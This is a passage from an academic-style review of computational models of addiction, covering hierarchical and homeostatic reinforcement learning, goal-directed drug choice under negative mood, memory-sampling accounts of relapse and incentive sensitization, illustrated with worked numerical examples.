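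Two features limit what the hierarchy can explain. The size of the conflict depends on the number of levels, which the model takes as given. With five levels and a D of 2, the drug's value at the bottom can exceed its value at the top by only 8, so a severe enough punishment would make the value negative at every level. More importantly, all the levels are model-free. Even the "cognitive" level at the top does not plan, and it learns that a drug is harmful only by experiencing the harm. A doctor's explanation of a liver test result could not change the value it gives the drug. Keramati and Gutkin suggest adding a planner at the top, which would leave the bias below it unchanged. Xia and Zhang describe another arrangement, in which a planner chooses a whole sequence of actions that then runs automatically, so an apparently habitual response could begin with a planned decision.

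### A worked choice between food and a drug

In 2023, Mahajan, Baths and Gutkin extended the hierarchy from learning values to choosing actions. Palod, Baths and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, then added discounting. Their simulated agent chooses between food worth 15 and a drug worth 15 followed by an unavoidable punishment of 10, so the drug is worth 5 in total. The hierarchy has three levels, each option consists of two smaller ones at the level below, and D is 3.

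Adding discounting took more than inserting a single γ into the equation. If γ is 0.9 and every level applies it to the value from above, food loses another tenth of its value with each transfer down the hierarchy. The agent would then value the same meal differently depending on how finely it divided the route. Two successive small steps can also belong to the same abstract state, and the agent then gives them the same value even though one is closer to the food.

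Palod and colleagues solved this by giving each level its own discount factor. One step at the top corresponds to two in the middle and four at the bottom. For a top-level factor of 0.9, the middle level uses the square root, about 0.949, and the bottom level uses the fourth root, about 0.974. Before a value moves down, the model removes the upper level's discounting, and the lower level then applies its own. In a test with two food rewards of 10, the value of the immediate reward settled at 9 and that of the delayed reward at 8.1 at every level.

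The following simplified calculation shows how the drug bias and discounting combine. In it, both options are one top-level step away, the drug's reward and punishment are combined into a single total of 5, and the full bias of 3 is added at each level.

| Level in control | No discounting: food / drug | γ = 0.8: food / drug | γ = 0.6: food / drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 15 / 8 | 12 / 7 | 9 / 6 |
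| Middle | 15 / 11 | 12 / 10 | 9 / 9 |
| Bottom | 15 / 14 | 12 / 13 | 9 / 12 |

Without discounting, the drug's value gets closer to food's at each lower level but never exceeds it. Discounting reduces food's real advantage from 10 to 8 and then to 6, but does not reduce the chemical bias. At γ = 0.8, the bottom level therefore assigns a higher value to the drug, although the top level still assigns a higher value to food. Discounting would raise the drug's relative value even more if the punishment came later than the drug's reward.

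In the full simulations too, the agent chose the drug more often when a lower level was in control, and steeper discounting increased drug choice at every level. In a second task, where the food arrived one step later than the drug, the lower levels preferred the drug whatever the discount factor. Palod and colleagues connect these results to the steep discounting that researchers often find in people with addictions, but they have not yet compared the model's choices with data from such people.

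They also acknowledge that removing and reapplying discounts may not be biologically realistic. A dopamine neuron would need information about how far away the reward is, though some recent recordings suggest that dopamine neurons carry such information.

Palod and colleagues fixed control at one level in each run, so their simulations do not explain how the lower levels gain control. Mahajan and colleagues had proposed a scheme that shares control among the levels according to the advantages and disadvantages of using each. How a real brain allocates control is still an open question, and the answer matters for treatment. In such a hierarchy, therapy could restore control to the upper levels while leaving the drug's high value intact at the lowest level. Stress or a single dose might then be enough to bring the old behaviour back.

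## Drug use as planned choice

Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, argues that drug seeking usually remains under the control of a person's plans, whereas habit theory holds that plans gradually lose that control. On this view, people with addictions seek a drug because they expect it to be worth having and know how to get it. Some people find a drug more rewarding than others do, so they expect more from it. For some of them, distress also raises the drug's expected value, because the drug temporarily relieves it. Withdrawal, pain, anxiety and low mood can all raise this value, and the increase may be large enough to outweigh a plan to abstain.

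### Flexible seeking and high value

People often find new ways to get drugs, which a system that can only repeat rewarded actions could not do. Hogarth, He and colleagues (2015), in *Negative mood reverses devaluation of goal-directed drug-seeking*, describe a related argument. Buying cigarettes in a shop takes different actions from buying them at a machine, but a bad mood feels much the same in both places, so a direct link from mood to movement could not select the right actions. Stored values also contain no record of what the reward was, so Pisupati, Langdon and colleagues (2024), in *The utility of a latent-cause framework for understanding addiction phenomena*, doubt that such values can explain craving for one particular drug.

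Addicted people also respond to incentives. In *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, Holton and Berridge (2014) note that airline pilots and anesthesiologists who must pass frequent random drug tests or lose their jobs are remarkably good at giving up drugs. In *Chasing the first high*, Bornstein and Pickard (2020) report that people with a substance use disorder often choose money when researchers offer them either money or crack cocaine on the spot. Redish's agent can also switch to a better alternative, but it would have to experience dismissal before learning to avoid it. These professionals respond to the threat alone, which suggests planning. They also have more to lose than most people, so their success rate is weak evidence of how easily others could stop.

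Much of the evidence that addicted people value drugs highly comes from demand tasks, in which people state how much of a drug they would use at a range of prices. Hogarth and Field (2020), in *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability*, count 41 studies of alcohol, 34 of nicotine and 10 of other drugs in which more dependent people had higher demand. They also collect 27 studies that used choice tasks, in which people repeatedly choose between a drug and another reward, usually represented by points or pictures. In all 27, more dependent people chose the drug more often. But these studies measured severity mainly by how often people said they used the drug, so it is not very surprising that people with higher severity also chose it more often in a laboratory. A strong habit could produce the same preference, so Hogarth relies on further experiments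 in which drug choice falls as soon as people have smoked their fill or read a health warning.

High value could also explain why some animals keep working for a drug despite foot shocks. Hogarth found 15 studies that measured this persistence and also measured the drug's value in a separate test, such as how hard an animal would work for a dose. In 11 studies, animals that persisted more also valued the drug more, while the other four found no such relationship. Hogarth speculates that the shock may distress the animals and give them another reason to take the drug.

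### Distress as a reason to use

Food is worth more to a hungry animal, but the animal may have to learn this by eating while hungry. Psychologists call this incentive learning. Hutcheson and colleagues showed something similar with heroin. Withdrawal made rats work harder at a heroin-seeking response, but only if they had previously taken heroin during withdrawal. The rats had never performed this response for heroin while in withdrawal, and they received none during the test, so they could not have formed a habit linking withdrawal to the response.

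Hogarth, He and colleagues ran a human version with 44 daily smokers who had not smoked for at least three hours. The smokers pressed one key to win tobacco points and another to win chocolate points. By the end of this stage they chose tobacco 71% of the time. They then had ten minutes to smoke as much of a cigarette as they liked. Next, 20 read gloomy statements while listening to Barber's Adagio for Strings, and 24 read cheerful statements while listening to Mozart. Finally, they chose between the keys again without seeing what they had won.

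The cheerful group chose tobacco less often than before, as one would expect of people who had just smoked, but the gloomy group did not. This difference alone could mean that sadness stopped people from using what they knew. But the 11 people in the gloomy group whose mood worsened most chose tobacco more often than before, which a failure of planning would not explain. However, the researchers identified these 11 only afterwards, and the 11 may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as being more depressed to begin with.

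*Depressive statements prime goal-directed alcohol-seeking in individuals who report drinking to cope* (Hogarth and Hardy, 2017) tested 123 mostly young drinkers, who chose between points for beer and points for chocolate after reading a sad or happy statement. The statements made no difference overall, and sad statements increased beer choice only among people who said they drank to cope with bad feelings (p = 0.004 for the interaction). People with more severe alcohol problems were no more sensitive to the statements than others.

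In a third experiment, Hogarth, Hardy and colleagues (2019, *Negative Mood Induction Increases Choice of Heroin Versus Food Pictures*) asked 46 people in treatment for heroin addiction and 25 people without an addiction to choose which of two small pictures to enlarge. The patients chose heroin pictures over food pictures 39% of the time at first and about 47% after sad music and statements. The comparison group's choices did not change significantly. However, the patients reported no overall change in mood, and no group of patients repeated the task without the sad material.

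Hogarth and Field's tables show the same pattern across more studies. People who used a drug to cope were more sensitive to a change in mood in eight of the ten studies that tested this, but more dependent people were more sensitive in only about half of the studies. Distress therefore seems to be a route into addiction for some people rather than a general feature of addiction. It may be an important route. Hogarth and Hardy cite a study by Crum and colleagues in which people who drank to cope were 3.1 times as likely to develop alcohol dependence later.

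### How a planner can choose badly

A model-based agent calculates the value of an action a in a state s from its consequences:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s′) is the reward there. The last term is the discounted value of the best action, a′, that the agent could take next. The sum is over all possible next states. This is the Bellman equation, and a planner solves it by searching forward through possible futures.

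Suppose an evening of drinking brings relief with a value of 4 and has a 50% chance of causing trouble the next day with a value of −12. Staying sober has a value of 0, and there is no discounting. An accurate planner would stay sober, but three kinds of fault could change the decision.

| Planner | Calculation | Value of drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4 − 0.5 × 12 | −2 |
| Values the relief at 7 | 7 − 0.5 × 12 | 1 |
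| Thinks the risk is 20% | 4 − 0.2 × 12 | 1.6 |
| Does not think ahead to the next day | 4 | 4 |

In Hogarth's account, valuing the relief at 7 need not be a mistake, because relief may be worth that much to someone in distress, even if the same person would value it at 4 on a better day. Information about the risks would help the third planner but not the second, who already knows them.

### Planning that ends in stored values

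Simon and Daw ask how a drug's effect on dopamine, which researchers usually link to stored values, could also influence a planner. Most simply, extra dopamine could inflate R, the planner's record of how rewarding the drug is. They doubt this because dopamine bursts move from the reward to the cue during learning. No reward arrives with the cue, so an error signal for immediate reward should not appear there. Dopamine seems better suited to updating Q, which includes future reward.

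Simon and Daw suggest instead that the two systems share values. To save time, a planner might search a few steps ahead and then use a stored value of Q for the rest. Consider someone who has just moved to a new town. A purely model-free agent has no stored value for walking down an unfamiliar street, but a planner can work out that the street leads to a bar. Suppose the walk has a reward of −1 and past drinking has inflated the stored value of being in a bar to 8. If the search stops at the bar, going there is worth 7. If the search continues through the drinking and the next day, using the accurate figures from the table, going there is worth −3. A planner that stops its search at the bar would therefore make a new plan to go there because of the inflated stored value.

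If it searched no steps ahead, this planner would be a model-free agent. Drug use could therefore change from planned to habitual as the search gradually shortens, rather than through a transfer of control between two separate systems.

It is still unclear why the search would stop at the bar. To explain this, Simon and Daw use Dyna, Richard Sutton's design in which an agent updates one set of stored values from both real and simulated experience. Because the agent cannot simulate everything, it must decide what to simulate first. One method, prioritized sweeping, starts from states whose values have just changed and works backwards to the actions that lead to them.

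With ordinary rewards, values settle and the agent moves on. If a drug keeps producing positive prediction errors, its value keeps changing, so the agent keeps returning to it. Each round of imagined experience raises the value of actions that might lead to the drug, including actions the agent has never tried. The agent pays less attention to other goals and to the drug's later harms. A drug cue could also prompt the agent to imagine that particular drug, which might explain why cravings are for a specific drug.

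This explanation depends on Redish's assumption that learning does not cancel the drug signal. If the drug's value settled, the drug would lose its priority. Simon and Daw also leave open whether a combined system could reproduce the devaluation results that Daw and colleagues explained with two separate ones. But some anatomical evidence supports combining them. Heinz and colleagues object to Hogarth's sharp distinction between planning and habit because the brain areas for the two overlap. If planners rely on stored values, a drug could distort even a planned choice through habit learning.

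### Chasing the first high

Bornstein and Pickard start from two puzzles. People continue using a drug after tolerance has made it less pleasant and its costs have grown, although an agent that kept a running average of its rewards would eventually stop. People also relapse after long abstinence, when they have learned nothing new in favour of the drug. Bornstein and Pickard propose that people estimate a drug's value at the moment of choice by recalling individual past experiences. The chance of recalling an experience depends on how closely it resembles the present:

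P(recall i) ∝ 1 / |s − sᵢ|

Here |s − sᵢ| is the difference between the present situation and the remembered one, and the situation includes the person's mood and goals. Each memory counts as evidence for or against the drug. The person adds up the evidence, V, and chooses the drug with probability

P(drug) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2zV))

where z is the amount of evidence the person needs before deciding.

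Suppose someone has taken a drug ten times. The first time was wonderful, worth 10, and each of the other nine was worth −2. Not taking the drug is worth 0. A running average that starts at zero, with a learning rate of 0.3, would be about −1.8. If the person recalled all ten occasions equally often, the average of the recalled values would be −0.8. Both values are below 0, so the drug looks like a worse choice than not taking it.

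Now suppose the first time was at a party and the person is at a similar party tonight. Let the difference from tonight be 1 for the first occasion and 3 for each of the other nine. The first high has a weight of 1 and the other nine occasions have a weight of one third each, for a total of 4. The person therefore recalls the first high 25% of the time instead of 10%, and the average recalled value is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = 1. With z = 1 and this average used as V, the probability of taking the drug rises from 17% under equal recall to 88%. Taking the drug becomes more likely than not once the first high makes up more than one in six of the memories recalled. All the memories are accurate, and the calculation requires no abnormal dopamine signal.

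The same process could cause relapse. During abstinence, a person forms good memories of life without the drug, and drug cues may begin to bring these to mind too. But the old memories remain, and stress may make the newer ones harder to recall. Bornstein and Pickard quote a person, several years sober, who passed a museum café and saw a couple drinking red wine. The person felt no craving for alcohol, but was overcome by thoughts of the romance and conversation that drinking had once seemed to make possible. Bornstein and Pickard suggest that treatment should help patients form a vivid picture of a good life without drugs and train them to recall it when they meet a drug cue.

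When memory sampling was proposed as an explanation of drug choice, nobody had tested it in people with a substance use disorder, and evidence from other settings is mixed. In *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation*, Mason, Brown and colleagues (2023) showed people sequences of numbers, then asked them to recall the numbers and say what they would pay for another draw. The amounts people offered reflected more than the numbers they could recall. *Uncertainty alters the balance between incremental learning and episodic memory* reports that people relied more on individual memories when their running averages were less certain. A person who has taken a drug hundreds of times should have a fairly certain average, unless the drug's effects or the surroundings keep changing.

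Another difficulty is that people who use opioids recall fewer specific events from their own lives. *The association between chronic alcohol, cannabis, and opioids use and autobiographical memory* reviews three studies with this result. In one of them, 55% of opioid users' memories were specific, compared with 73% in the control group. Users may still have a few very vivid memories of the drug, but researchers would need to show that they do and that these memories influence choice.

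### Using a drug while wanting to stop

Many people take a drug after sincerely telling others that they want to quit. Hogarth explains that they express the wish at one time and take the drug at another. Someone who feels calm may value abstinence more than the drug. When distress raises the drug's expected value, that preference reverses, and it may reverse again the next morning. Hogarth and Hardy compare this to intense hunger overruling a plan to lose weight. The alternatives to drug use may also have little value to the person. Shuai, Magner-Parsons and Hogarth (2023), in *Drinking to Cope is Uniquely Associated with Less Specific and Bleaker Future*, found that young hazardous drinkers who drank to cope described vaguer and bleaker goals for their futures.

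The experiments support only part of this answer. They show that a bad mood can cancel the effect of having just smoked when the alternative is chocolate. Hogarth and Hardy think it plausible that mood could also outweigh the loss of a job or a family, but that is a much larger effect. The answer also works less well for people who say they do not want the drug even as they take it. If expected value controls the choice, the drug should seem worth taking at that moment, even if the person regrets it an hour later. Researchers could test this by asking people, just before they use the drug, what they expect from it, instead of relying on what they say in a clinic.

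## Drug taking as regulation of an internal state

Hogarth's account depends on a drug being worth more to a person when they are distressed, but it has no formula for how much more. Homeostatic models provide one. In most reinforcement-learning models, the modeller sets the reward for each outcome. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) instead calculate the reward from the state of the body.

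### Reward as a fall in drive

The body has an internal state H, such as its temperature or glucose level, and a setpoint H*, the level it defends. Drive is the motivation that comes from being away from the setpoint, and it grows with the distance. A simple version uses the squared distance:

Drive(H) = (H* − H)²

If an outcome changes the state by K, its reward is the fall in drive that it produces:

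r = Drive(H) − Drive(H + K)

Suppose the setpoint is 10 and a dose of a drug raises the state by 3. From a state of 4, the dose reduces drive from 36 to 9, so its reward is 27. From a state of 8, it reduces drive from 4 to 1, so its reward is 3. From a state of 9, it overshoots the setpoint by enough to increase drive from 1 to 4, so its reward is −3, a punishment. A dose is rewarding only if the state is below the setpoint by more than half the rise the dose produces.

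The full theory covers many internal variables. It raises each gap to a power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root of the sum. When n > m > 1, a strong need makes satisfying a different one less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin give the example of hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour. With n = 4 and m = 2, a meal that closes a gap of 3 is worth 9 to an animal with no other need, but only about 2.4 to an animal that is also 4 units short of something else. If a drug created a large new need, other rewards would therefore lose value, as they often do in addiction.

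The agent learns from this reward with an ordinary prediction error, and the values it learns depend on its internal state as well as its surroundings. It cannot wait for digestion to reveal a meal's effect, so it estimates K from taste and smell. Keramati and Gutkin use this reliance on taste and smell to explain why food injected into a vein is not rewarding, even though it reduces hunger. But rats readily work for intravenous cocaine, which they cannot taste, so a homeostatic model of cocaine must assume that the brain detects the drug's effect in some other way.

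### Why the agent stays near its setpoint

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximizes this reward also keeps its total deviation from the setpoint as small as possible, provided it discounts the future. Each reward is the difference between two successive drives, so most of the terms combine when they are added up:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = Drive(H₀) − (1 − γ) × [Drive(H₁) + γDrive(H₂) + …]

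The agent cannot change its starting drive, Drive(H₀), so it can increase its total reward only by reducing the sum in the brackets, which is its discounted deviation from the setpoint. The table shows three ways to get from a state of 4 to the setpoint of 10 with doses of 3, assuming the drug does not wear off.

| Path | Drive after each step | Total reward, γ = 0.9 | Total reward, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
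| Take two doses | 9, 0 | 35.1 | 36 |
| Wait one step, then take two doses | 36, 9, 0 | 31.6 | 36 |
| Fall to 1, then take three doses | 81, 36, 9, 0 | 23.9 | 36 |

The agent takes the shortest path with discounting. Otherwise it is indifferent between the direct path and a dangerous detour, because it eventually makes up every loss.

An agent of this kind could take too much of a drug because of a fault in its setpoint, its internal state or its estimate of what the drug does, even if it learns and plans correctly.

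The theory also explains a form of tolerance that depends on learning. Mansfield and Cunningham injected rats with alcohol each day after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered the rats' body temperature on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response to the cue. Warming up in advance left it closer to its setpoint once the alcohol took effect, so the response was rewarding even though the agent was not yet cold.

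### Titration, tolerance and escalation

Rats that can press a lever for cocaine space their doses fairly regularly and wait longer after larger doses, a pattern pharmacologists call titration. A homeostatic agent does the same. Suppose the agent has a setpoint of 10, takes doses of 3, and judges each dose by its immediate reward, and that half the drug leaves its body every ten minutes. It waits until the drug level falls to 8.5, takes a dose that raises the level to 11.5, and waits again.

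| Setpoint | Size of dose | Minutes between doses | Drug taken per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4.4 | 41 |
| 10 | 6 | 8.9 | 40 |
| 16 | 3 | 2.7 | 66 |
| 16 | 6 | 5.5 | 66 |

Doubling the dose hardly changes the amount of drug the agent takes per hour, but raising the setpoint to 16 increases it by about 60% at either dose. At the start of a session, the agent has no drug in its body and immediately takes several doses, a burst researchers call loading. It takes three doses of 3 with a setpoint of 10, and five with a setpoint of 16.

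A higher setpoint also makes each dose more rewarding. From a state of 8, a dose of 3 is worth 3 when the setpoint is 10. When the setpoint is 16, the same dose reduces drive from 64 to 25 and is worth 39. This fits escalation well, but tolerance is harder to explain, because people who develop tolerance usually get less pleasure from the same dose. In the setpoint theories described in *The traps of adaptation*, a small dose causes euphoria when the setpoint is low but is no longer enough after the setpoint has risen. On that view, pleasure depends on where the dose leaves the user relative to the setpoint. In the example, the dose used to take the user 1 unit above the setpoint and now leaves them 5 units below it. Reward in Keramati and Gutkin's sense can therefore rise while pleasure falls.

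### A setpoint that moves with use

The 2014 theory had a fixed setpoint, which Keramati and Gutkin listed as a limitation. They suggested that a setpoint that changed with experience might explain tolerance and addiction. In 2017 Keramati and others developed the idea into a model of cocaine addiction. According to Redish, the simulated animal tries to keep the cocaine in its body at a setpoint and seeks the drug when elimination lowers the level below it. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) calls the model an allostatic extension of the theory and reports that it reproduces escalating intake and relapses that depend on dose.

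In the main experiments on escalation, Ahmed and Koob gave some rats access to cocaine for one hour a day and others for six. The short-access rats kept their intake steady, while the long-access rats took more from day to day. *Protracted Abstinence From Extended Cocaine Self-Administration Is Associated With Hypodopaminergic Activity* reports the same difference in a later experiment. Its long-access rats increased their intake even in the first hour of each session, so the extra time alone did not explain the increase.

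A moving setpoint can explain this difference. Suppose that each dose raises the agent's setpoint by 0.01, and that the setpoint falls by 0.2 between sessions but never below 10. In a one-hour session the agent takes about 17 doses, and its setpoint recovers completely by the next day. In a six-hour session it takes about 90 doses, so most of the increase remains. The higher setpoint then leads to more doses in the next session, and after seven sessions it has passed 16. (The setpoint in this example would rise for ever, so a realistic model needs a ceiling.)

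Keramati, Ahmed and Gutkin (2017), in *Misdeed of the need*, use this approach to argue that addiction is not a complete transfer of control from planning to habit. They propose that a drug changes the structure of an animal's needs, and therefore its goals, so that drug-related goals come to dominate. The homeostatic definition of reward suits a planner, which can recalculate the value of a dose as soon as its internal state changes, but Keramati and Gutkin point out that habit learning can use it too. Escalation alone therefore cannot show that drug seeking is goal-directed.

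Relapse after a small dose of the drug is harder to explain, because the dose brings the animal closer to its setpoint and reduces its drive, which might be expected to reduce drug seeking. A homeostatic learner could still relapse because its values depend on its internal state. If it learned while drug-free that the lever no longer works, a small dose would put it in a state where the lever still had its old value.

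### A higher setpoint or a lower baseline

Ahmed and Koob had already built a quantitative model of escalation. In their model, an animal takes cocaine to bring the responsiveness of its brain's reward system closer to a desired level, or setpoint. With repeated use, the reward system becomes less responsive, so the gap widens and the animal takes more. In Keramati's model, the gap widens because the setpoint moves away from the animal's current state.

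Drug choices may not reveal whether an agent's setpoint has risen or its internal state has fallen, because drive depends only on the gap between them. A dose of 3 is worth 39 both to an agent at 8 with a setpoint of 16 and to an agent at 2 with a setpoint of 10. *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis* takes Ahmed and Koob's approach but lets the setpoint drift, worsening during drug use and improving during healthy behaviour.

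A direct measure of the reward system is more informative. Rats will work for weak electrical stimulation of certain brain areas, and the weakest current they find rewarding is their reward threshold. A higher threshold means a less responsive reward system. Dezfouli and colleagues gave their model a rising basal reward level because thresholds rose in Ahmed and Koob's long-access rats. According to *The dark side of emotion*, the thresholds rose before cocaine intake did, the two increases correlated closely, and the thresholds did not return to normal between sessions. Other experiments found similar results with methamphetamine, heroin and nicotine. These results support a lowered baseline, although the setpoint could also have moved.

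Researchers using a homeostatic model could also mistake an unusually attractive reward for a stronger need. To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus, T, to the reward from very tasty food, whether or not the animal was hungry. If drive is the squared distance from the setpoint, adding this bonus to a dose of size K has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K). For example, a bonus of 12 on a dose of 3 makes an agent with a setpoint of 10 behave as if its setpoint were 12. An experimenter could detect a bonus that is the same for every dose, because the apparent shift would be larger for smaller doses. But if the bonus is proportional to the dose, the shift is constant, and researchers would need physiological evidence to distinguish a higher setpoint from a direct boost to reward.

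### Tolerance or a changed need?

Another explanation of escalation is that each dose has less effect. In one experiment, rats took cocaine faster when their sessions came every eight hours instead of once a day. *Differential effects of acute and chronic antagonist and an irreversible antagonist treatment* suggests that the rats may have become tolerant, perhaps because they had fewer dopamine receptors. In homeostatic terms, K would have fallen while H* stayed the same.

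Supporters of the setpoint theory cite the dose-response curve, which shows how many doses an animal takes at each dose size. According to *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure*, the curve for drugs such as cocaine moves upwards after escalation. A change in sensitivity alone could not easily explain this, because tolerance should move the curve sideways, so that an animal responds to a large dose as it used to respond to a small one.

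But this argument needs a curve with a peak. Where the number of doses is inversely proportional to dose size, as it almost is in the table of doses, an upward shift of the curve looks the same as a sideways shift. *The ascending limb of the cocaine unit dose–response function in rats* argues that the rising part of the curve is an artefact, because it appeared when rats had to press the lever 50 times for each dose but not when one press was enough. The smallest dose that a rat will work for may be a better guide, since tolerance should raise it.

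Escalation may also begin earlier than the contrast between short and long access suggests. In *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, genetically diverse rats took more cocaine from their second short-access session onward. A model with a moving setpoint can fit this result if the setpoint recovers only partly between short sessions, but the study attributes the increase to the motivational pull of reward cues.

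### The satiety threshold

A simpler account of titration does not involve reward at all. Tsibulsky and Norman (1999), in *Satiety threshold*, predict the time between a rat's injections from only the size of the dose, the half-life of cocaine and a threshold amount of cocaine in the body. When the level falls to this satiety threshold, the rat almost always takes another dose. If S is the threshold, K the dose and h the half-life, simple exponential elimination gives

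time between doses = h × log₂(1 + K/S)

With a threshold of 8.5, a dose of 3 and a half-life of ten minutes, the interval between doses is 4.4 minutes, the same as for the homeostatic agent with a setpoint of 10. Regular dosing is therefore not evidence for one account over the other.

A sudden cut in the dose can distinguish the homeostatic account from the threshold account. A homeostatic agent tries to stay close to its setpoint, while a threshold agent only keeps the level above a minimum. If the dose falls from 3 to 0.5, the homeostatic agent still waits until the level drops to 8.5, because it expects a large dose. After the first small dose, it quickly takes two more to reach its setpoint of 10, then settles into a new rhythm. A threshold agent takes one dose at 8.5 and waits until the level returns to 8.5, so it changes to the new rate without a burst. In published simulations, Keramati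 and Gutkin's model produced the burst, while a classical model without learning did not. Redish reports that Keramati's cocaine paper found brief changes in behaviour after a dose change that a simple setpoint could not explain, especially when rats gained more access to the drug. These changes are good evidence that rats learn what to expect from a dose.

Other evidence favours the threshold account. Its later versions add a lower limit, the remission threshold, and propose that cocaine itself triggers lever pressing whenever its level lies between the two thresholds. A rat therefore stops pressing when the level falls below the remission threshold. In a homeostatic model, drive has increased by then, so the rat should stop only because it has learned that pressing no longer works.

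*Dramatic increase in lever-pressing activity in rats after training* reports that rats trained on a schedule in which each successive dose of cocaine required more presses then pressed much more as the drug left their bodies, but stopped no sooner or later than before. If unrewarded presses had taught them to stop, the extra presses should have made them stop sooner. The time between doses also stayed the same when each dose required few presses, which suggests that training had increased the rats' effort without changing the cocaine level they maintained. A small dose could also restart pressing by raising the cocaine level above the lower threshold, which is a simpler explanation of relapse than a value that depends on the internal state.

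The threshold account can describe escalation as a rise in the satiety threshold, S, but it needs an allostatic process to explain why S would rise with long access.

### Opioids, alcohol and nicotine

Yoshida and colleagues' 2025 review describes a homeostatic reinforcement-learning model for only one addictive drug, cocaine. Researchers are still developing the general theory. Earlier versions did not explain how anticipatory responses build up gradually from trial to trial. *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis*, a 2025 preprint, addresses this gap.

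For other drugs, models more often use Solomon and Corbit's opponent-process theory, in which a pleasant reaction sets off an unpleasant one that lasts longer and grows stronger with repeated use. Gutkin and others applied the theory to nicotine in 2006, and *From Occasional Choices to Inevitable Musts* (Metin and Sengor, 2012) combined it with reinforcement learning in a simulated smoker. A recent simulation in *Cognitive neurodynamics of affective disorders* models mood as the pleasant reaction minus the unpleasant one, and divides the unpleasant reaction into a fast part, like withdrawal, and a slow part. If each exposure comes before the reaction to the last one has worn off, the slow part accumulates and mood drifts downwards.

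Animal studies of opioids support some parts of the setpoint theory better than others. In *Addiction-Like Severity Predicts Prolonged Oxycodone Withdrawal-Induced Allodynia in Genetically Diverse Rats*, rats that took more oxycodone, or worked harder for it, became more sensitive to pain a day after withdrawal. But their tolerance to the drug's painkilling effect did not predict this sensitivity. If one raised setpoint caused both tolerance and withdrawal symptoms, the two should be correlated. Tolerance to the drug's rewarding effects, which the study did not measure, might still correlate with withdrawal symptoms, since it may develop separately from tolerance to pain relief.

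Results on alcohol from rats and people seem to conflict. *Motivating Effects of Negative-hedonic Valence Encoded in Engrams* reports that dependent rats were in a strongly negative state during withdrawal and that drinking reversed it. In people, King and colleagues recorded how drinkers with and without alcohol use disorder felt during three hours of ordinary drinking. Those with the disorder reported more stimulation, liking and wanting than those without it, but their relief was small and no greater. The results were similar in people who also had depression. Allostasis theory predicts less pleasure and more relief in people with the disorder, as Heilig (2025) explains in *A Fresh Look at the Allostasis Theory of Addiction*.

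Heilig, whose research follows the allostasis theory, calls King's findings a serious challenge but thinks the theory could still hold for people with more advanced addiction. None of King's drinkers was seeking treatment or wanted to stop, and almost half of those with alcohol use disorder had a mild form. The findings are less damaging to Keramati and Gutkin's equations than to the usual account of allostasis. In the equations, a higher setpoint makes a drink more rewarding, but they do not specify whether the drinker feels that reward as pleasure or relief.

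## Craving as a change in the value of learned cues

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that people can come to want a drug more without enjoying it more. Their incentive-sensitization theory separates "liking", the pleasure of consuming a reward, from "wanting" (incentive salience), the motivational pull of the reward and of the cues that predict it. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson attribute "wanting" to large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, and "liking" to smaller, more fragile systems that do not depend on it. Repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems more reactive for a long time, a change called sensitization. Drug cues then trigger much stronger "wanting", even in someone who expects little pleasure from the drug and no longer has withdrawal symptoms to relieve.

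In Hogarth's account, a person takes a drug because it seems worth having at that moment. Under incentive-sensitization theory, a person can feel drawn to the drug even while judging that it is not worth having.

### Why stored values are not enough

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes two older ideas that the theory draws on. In the 1970s, Dalbir Bindra suggested that a cue takes on some of the motivational features of the reward it predicts. In the 1980s, Frederick Toates added that how strongly a cue attracts an animal also depends on the state of the animal's body, so a food cue attracts a hungry animal more than a full one.

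Toates's idea is hard to explain with temporal-difference learning. McClure, Daw and Montague proposed that incentive salience is a cue's stored value, V(s), which changes only when the agent experiences a prediction error. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, objected that a cue's incentive salience can change as soon as the body's state changes, before the animal learns anything new.

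The clearest demonstration uses salt. Laboratory rats get plenty of sodium, so an experimenter can make them sodium-deficient for the first time in their lives. Robinson and Berridge (2013) did this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. (This is Mike Robinson, not the co-founder of the theory.) They first gave 12 rats at least 50 training trials in which a metal lever slid into the chamber with a sound, and then a tube squirted a 9% salt solution (about three times as salty as seawater) into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

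Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. This happened both in rats that usually approach a reward cue and in rats that usually go straight to the food dish.

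Later that day the rats tasted the salt again and showed signs of enjoying it, such as licking their paws. This did not make the salt lever more attractive, so the rats had apparently already adjusted its value in full. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the lever partly repelled them again.

A stored value cannot explain the first approach to the salt lever. Suppose training had given the lever a value of −1.3. No salt arrived between the injection and the test, so no prediction error could have changed that value. Even if salt had arrived and was now worth 1, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 would have needed eight tastes to raise the lever's value above zero. The same problem would affect the homeostatic learner in Keramati and Gutkin's theory if it relied on stored values alone, because it learns values for each internal state and has none for a state it has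 never been in.

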